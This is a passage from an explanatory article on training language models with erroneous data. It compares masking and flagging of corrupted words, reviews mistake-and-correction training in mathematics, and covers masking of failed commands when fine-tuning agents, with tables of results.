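| Errors in context only | "soup" | "coffee" |
| Errors in both | "soup" | "soup" |
| Errors masked | "soup" | nothing at this position |
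| Errors flagged | "soup", marked as unreliable | "soup" |

Damage here means the increase in loss on clean, unseen text compared with a model trained on clean text. Random and plausible wrong words did similar damage when they appeared in both the context and the targets. Plausible words did less damage than random ones when the errors were only in the targets, and more when they were only in the context. With 10 percent of words replaced, the difference in damage was 0.06 to 0.09 for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 for context. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and in Qwen3 models that had already been pretrained. With 3 percent of words replaced, the difference shrank to 0.03 for targets and 0.01 for context.

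The wrong targets can do only limited harm, because nine in ten targets are still correct. A model that learned the corrupted targets perfectly would give each correct word at least 90 percent of its proper probability, so its loss on clean text would rise by at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Random words should come close to that limit, because nearly all the probability they take goes to words that don't fit the context. Plausible words do less harm, since a word like "soup" is correct in many other texts. If they raise the loss by 0.06 to 0.09 less than random words do, masking them can lower it by only a few hundredths.

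Corrupted words probably do damage as context by changing how much the model relies on the words it reads. "Parliament" is so out of place after "a pot of" that a model can learn to ignore it. Nothing shows that "soup" is wrong until the beans appear, so a model that often reads such words may learn to rely less on every word, including the correct ones in clean text. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, more plausible replacements did slightly less damage as context when they also suited the text that followed, and more damage when they didn't.

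Yuan and colleagues saw a similar effect with longer passages. They replaced stretches of 32 tokens with text generated by a medium-sized GPT-2 model, then returned to the human original. The model's loss on the first human token rose by 8.7 to 9.6, depending on the sampling method, compared with 6.4 after 32 random tokens.

### A mask and a flag on the same words

To compare treatments of the plausible wrong words, Yuan and colleagues calculated the share of the damage that each one recovered:

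$$\text{recovered} = \frac{V_{\text{untreated}} - V_{\text{treated}}}{V_{\text{untreated}} - V_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $V$ is the loss on clean text, and the untreated model is the one with errors in both copies. Masking every wrong word recovered −13 percent on GPT-2 and −0.3 percent on SmolLM2, so the masked GPT-2 model was slightly worse than the model trained on the errors without a mask.

The mask leaves "soup" in the context of every later prediction, and that is the larger source of damage. It also removes about a tenth of all training targets without putting the right words in their place. A developer with naturally corrupted text usually can't train on "coffee" at that position, because they don't know the original word. A model trained without the mask still learns something from "soup", such as what sort of thing comes in a pot. That may be why masking gave worse results than not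 masking on GPT-2. The lost targets may have mattered less to SmolLM2, which trained on about three times as many tokens in this comparison.

The flag uses the same knowledge of where the errors are, but it acts on the context. It adds a learned list of numbers to each word's input embedding:

$$h_i = e(x_i) + s\,r_{f_i}$$

$e(x_i)$ is the word's usual embedding, $f_i$ is 1 for a wrong word and 0 for any other, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two learned lists, and $s$ sets their strength. Unlike the marker that Lee and colleagues put before hazardous sentences, the flag is not a token, so the model never has to predict it. In tests on clean text, every word is flagged as reliable.

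Flagging the wrong words recovered 39 percent of the damage on GPT-2 and 41 percent on SmolLM2, even though the models were still trained to predict them all. Flagging random positions at the same rate on GPT-2 recovered −1 percent, so the benefit came from flagging the words that were wrong.

These percentages describe how well the models predict clean text. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often the models wrote the wrong words, but the mask would probably do better than the flag on that measure. In most similar sentences "coffee" is intact and the model is trained to predict it, so masking should push the probability of the inserted errors towards zero, as in other mixed contexts. The flag comes after the word, so the flagged model has to predict the word without it and should still learn to give the inserted errors a combined probability of about 10 percent. A developer could use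 the mask and the flag together, but Yuan and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted how often models repeated the errors in their training data. They pretrained the models on computer-generated school mathematics problems, in which each sentence of the solution names a quantity and calculates it. To create an error, they inserted the name of a quantity that can't be calculated yet because it depends on others not yet calculated, followed by a special "go back" token and then the correct step.

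They inserted a mistake before each step with a fixed probability $r$, between 0.01 and 0.5, and after each mistake another could follow with the same probability. That gives an average of $r/(1-r)$ mistakes per step, which is one for every four steps at $r = 0.2$ and one for every step at $r = 0.5$. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the tests, which included problems longer than any in training:

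| Mistake rate $r$ | Ordinary loss | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Training on solutions that contained mistakes and corrections made the models more accurate, and masking the mistakes barely changed the accuracy. The models also made few mistakes when they solved problems. At $r = 0.2$, a 20-step solution in the training data contains five mistakes on average, but the model trained without a mask went back to correct a mistake fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At $r = 0.5$, a training solution of that length would contain about 20 mistakes, and the model went back two to four times, or less often when the mistakes were masked.

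Ye and colleagues attribute the low counts to the correct steps that appear in the same contexts. At $r = 0.2$, the next step in the data is correct 80 percent of the time. At $r = 0.5$, half the next steps are wrong, but they are spread over more possibilities than the correct ones. If two correct steps and eight wrong ones are available, each correct step has a probability of 25 percent and each wrong one about 6 percent. A model that writes the most likely continuation will therefore choose a correct step even without a mask.

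Masking should still lower the combined probability of the wrong steps from 50 percent towards zero. Greedy decoding hides most of that difference because it always picks the most likely continuation, and it may have done the same in the toxicity experiments. With sampling from the full distribution, the unmasked model would probably make far more mistakes than the masked one.

The "go back" token also serves much the same purpose as the flag of Yuan and colleagues. It marks the words just before it as ones to disregard, so the mistakes should do little harm as context.

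Masking didn't help when the supposed mistakes were poorly chosen. Ye and colleagues tried an easier method that inserts a later step from the same solution, which is sometimes a valid next step. At $r = 0.5$, accuracy fell to 74.6 percent with an ordinary loss and 73.1 percent with the mask. The mask covers the inserted step but not the "go back" token, so both models still learned to abandon some correct steps, which may explain the fall.

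The mask mattered more when Ye and colleagues started from a model pretrained on error-free solutions. They fine-tuned it at $r = 0.2$ with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small additions to them. With the smallest additions, accuracy was 85.2 percent without a mask and 90.5 percent with one, both below the original model's 91.8 percent. With the largest, the mask made a difference of about one point. When they trained all the parameters, accuracy reached 96.9 percent with or without the mask. When the update is small, learning to make mistakes can apparently be easier than learning to correct them.

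### Failed steps in agent training

Language models that work as agents run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers often train them on records of another model's attempts, in which some commands fail and the model then recovers. Many developers now mask the failed commands, as *Let It Flow* (2025) describes for software agents. The error message and the recovery stay in the record.

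Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, made a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to analyse satellite data, using 1,200 records for each kind of training, and tested them on 176 new tasks. The last two rows of the table use identical records and differ only in the mask:

| Training records | 4B: actions that failed | 4B: tasks solved | 8B: actions that failed | 8B: tasks solved |
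|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 31.8% | 53.1% | 19.3% |
| Error-free | 57.4% | 33.5% | 57.8% | 35.2% |
| With errors, ordinary loss | 36.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 44.9% |
| With errors, masked | 31.6% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 46.6% |

Compared with ordinary training on the same data, the mask reduced the share of failed actions by about a seventh in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one. This is direct evidence that masking made an unwanted kind of output less common. The gains in tasks solved were only seven and three tasks, so they could be partly luck.

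Most of the improvement over training on error-free records came from including the errors and recoveries at all. Models trained only on error-free records failed more often than untrained ones, probably because they had no examples of what to do after an error. The comparison is imperfect because people had checked the commands in the error-free records and another model had produced the rest.

The mask may have helped more here than in the mathematics experiment because real failures are less random. If the model that produced the records always misuses a tool in the same way, the wrong command can be the most likely next step in the data. A model trained without a mask would then produce that command, even when it always writes the most likely continuation.

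Even with the mask, the smaller model's actions failed 31.6 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which makes actions from relatively successful attempts more likely and actions from unsuccessful ones less likely. Rewarding only the final answer reduced the failure rate to 10.3 percent. Adding rewards for partial progress, penalties for errors and a rule that protects recoveries reduced it to 6.1 percent. The model was now also learning from its own attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making actions from unsuccessful attempts less likely.

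Other controlled comparisons measured only how well the agents did their tasks, and found that masking had small or uneven benefits. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), removing the mask on failed steps lowered the share of software bugs that the agents fixed from 42.2 to 40.2 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 52.6 to 50.4 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, found an average score of 0.672 with the mask and 0.665 without it. Without the mask, their agent did worse on new simulated science experiments (0.576 against 0.660) but better on familiar household tasks (0.816 against 0.716). They suggest that wrong actions do less harm in the household tasks, which leaves the agent free to explore.

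*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same idea to answers instead of actions. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solutions in which a first answer is checked and, if wrong, revised. Accuracy fell on every benchmark when the wrong first answers were left unmasked.

Penalising failed attempts can do more harm than training on them. *Terminal-World* (2026) trained agents to use the command line, with an ordinary loss on both successful and failed attempts. Leaving out the failed attempts made the agents worse, and using a negative loss on them was worse still. A failed attempt usually contains many sensible commands and some useful recoveries, and penalising the whole attempt makes those less likely too. Masking only the failed commands would avoid that problem, but *Terminal-World* did not include this in the comparison.
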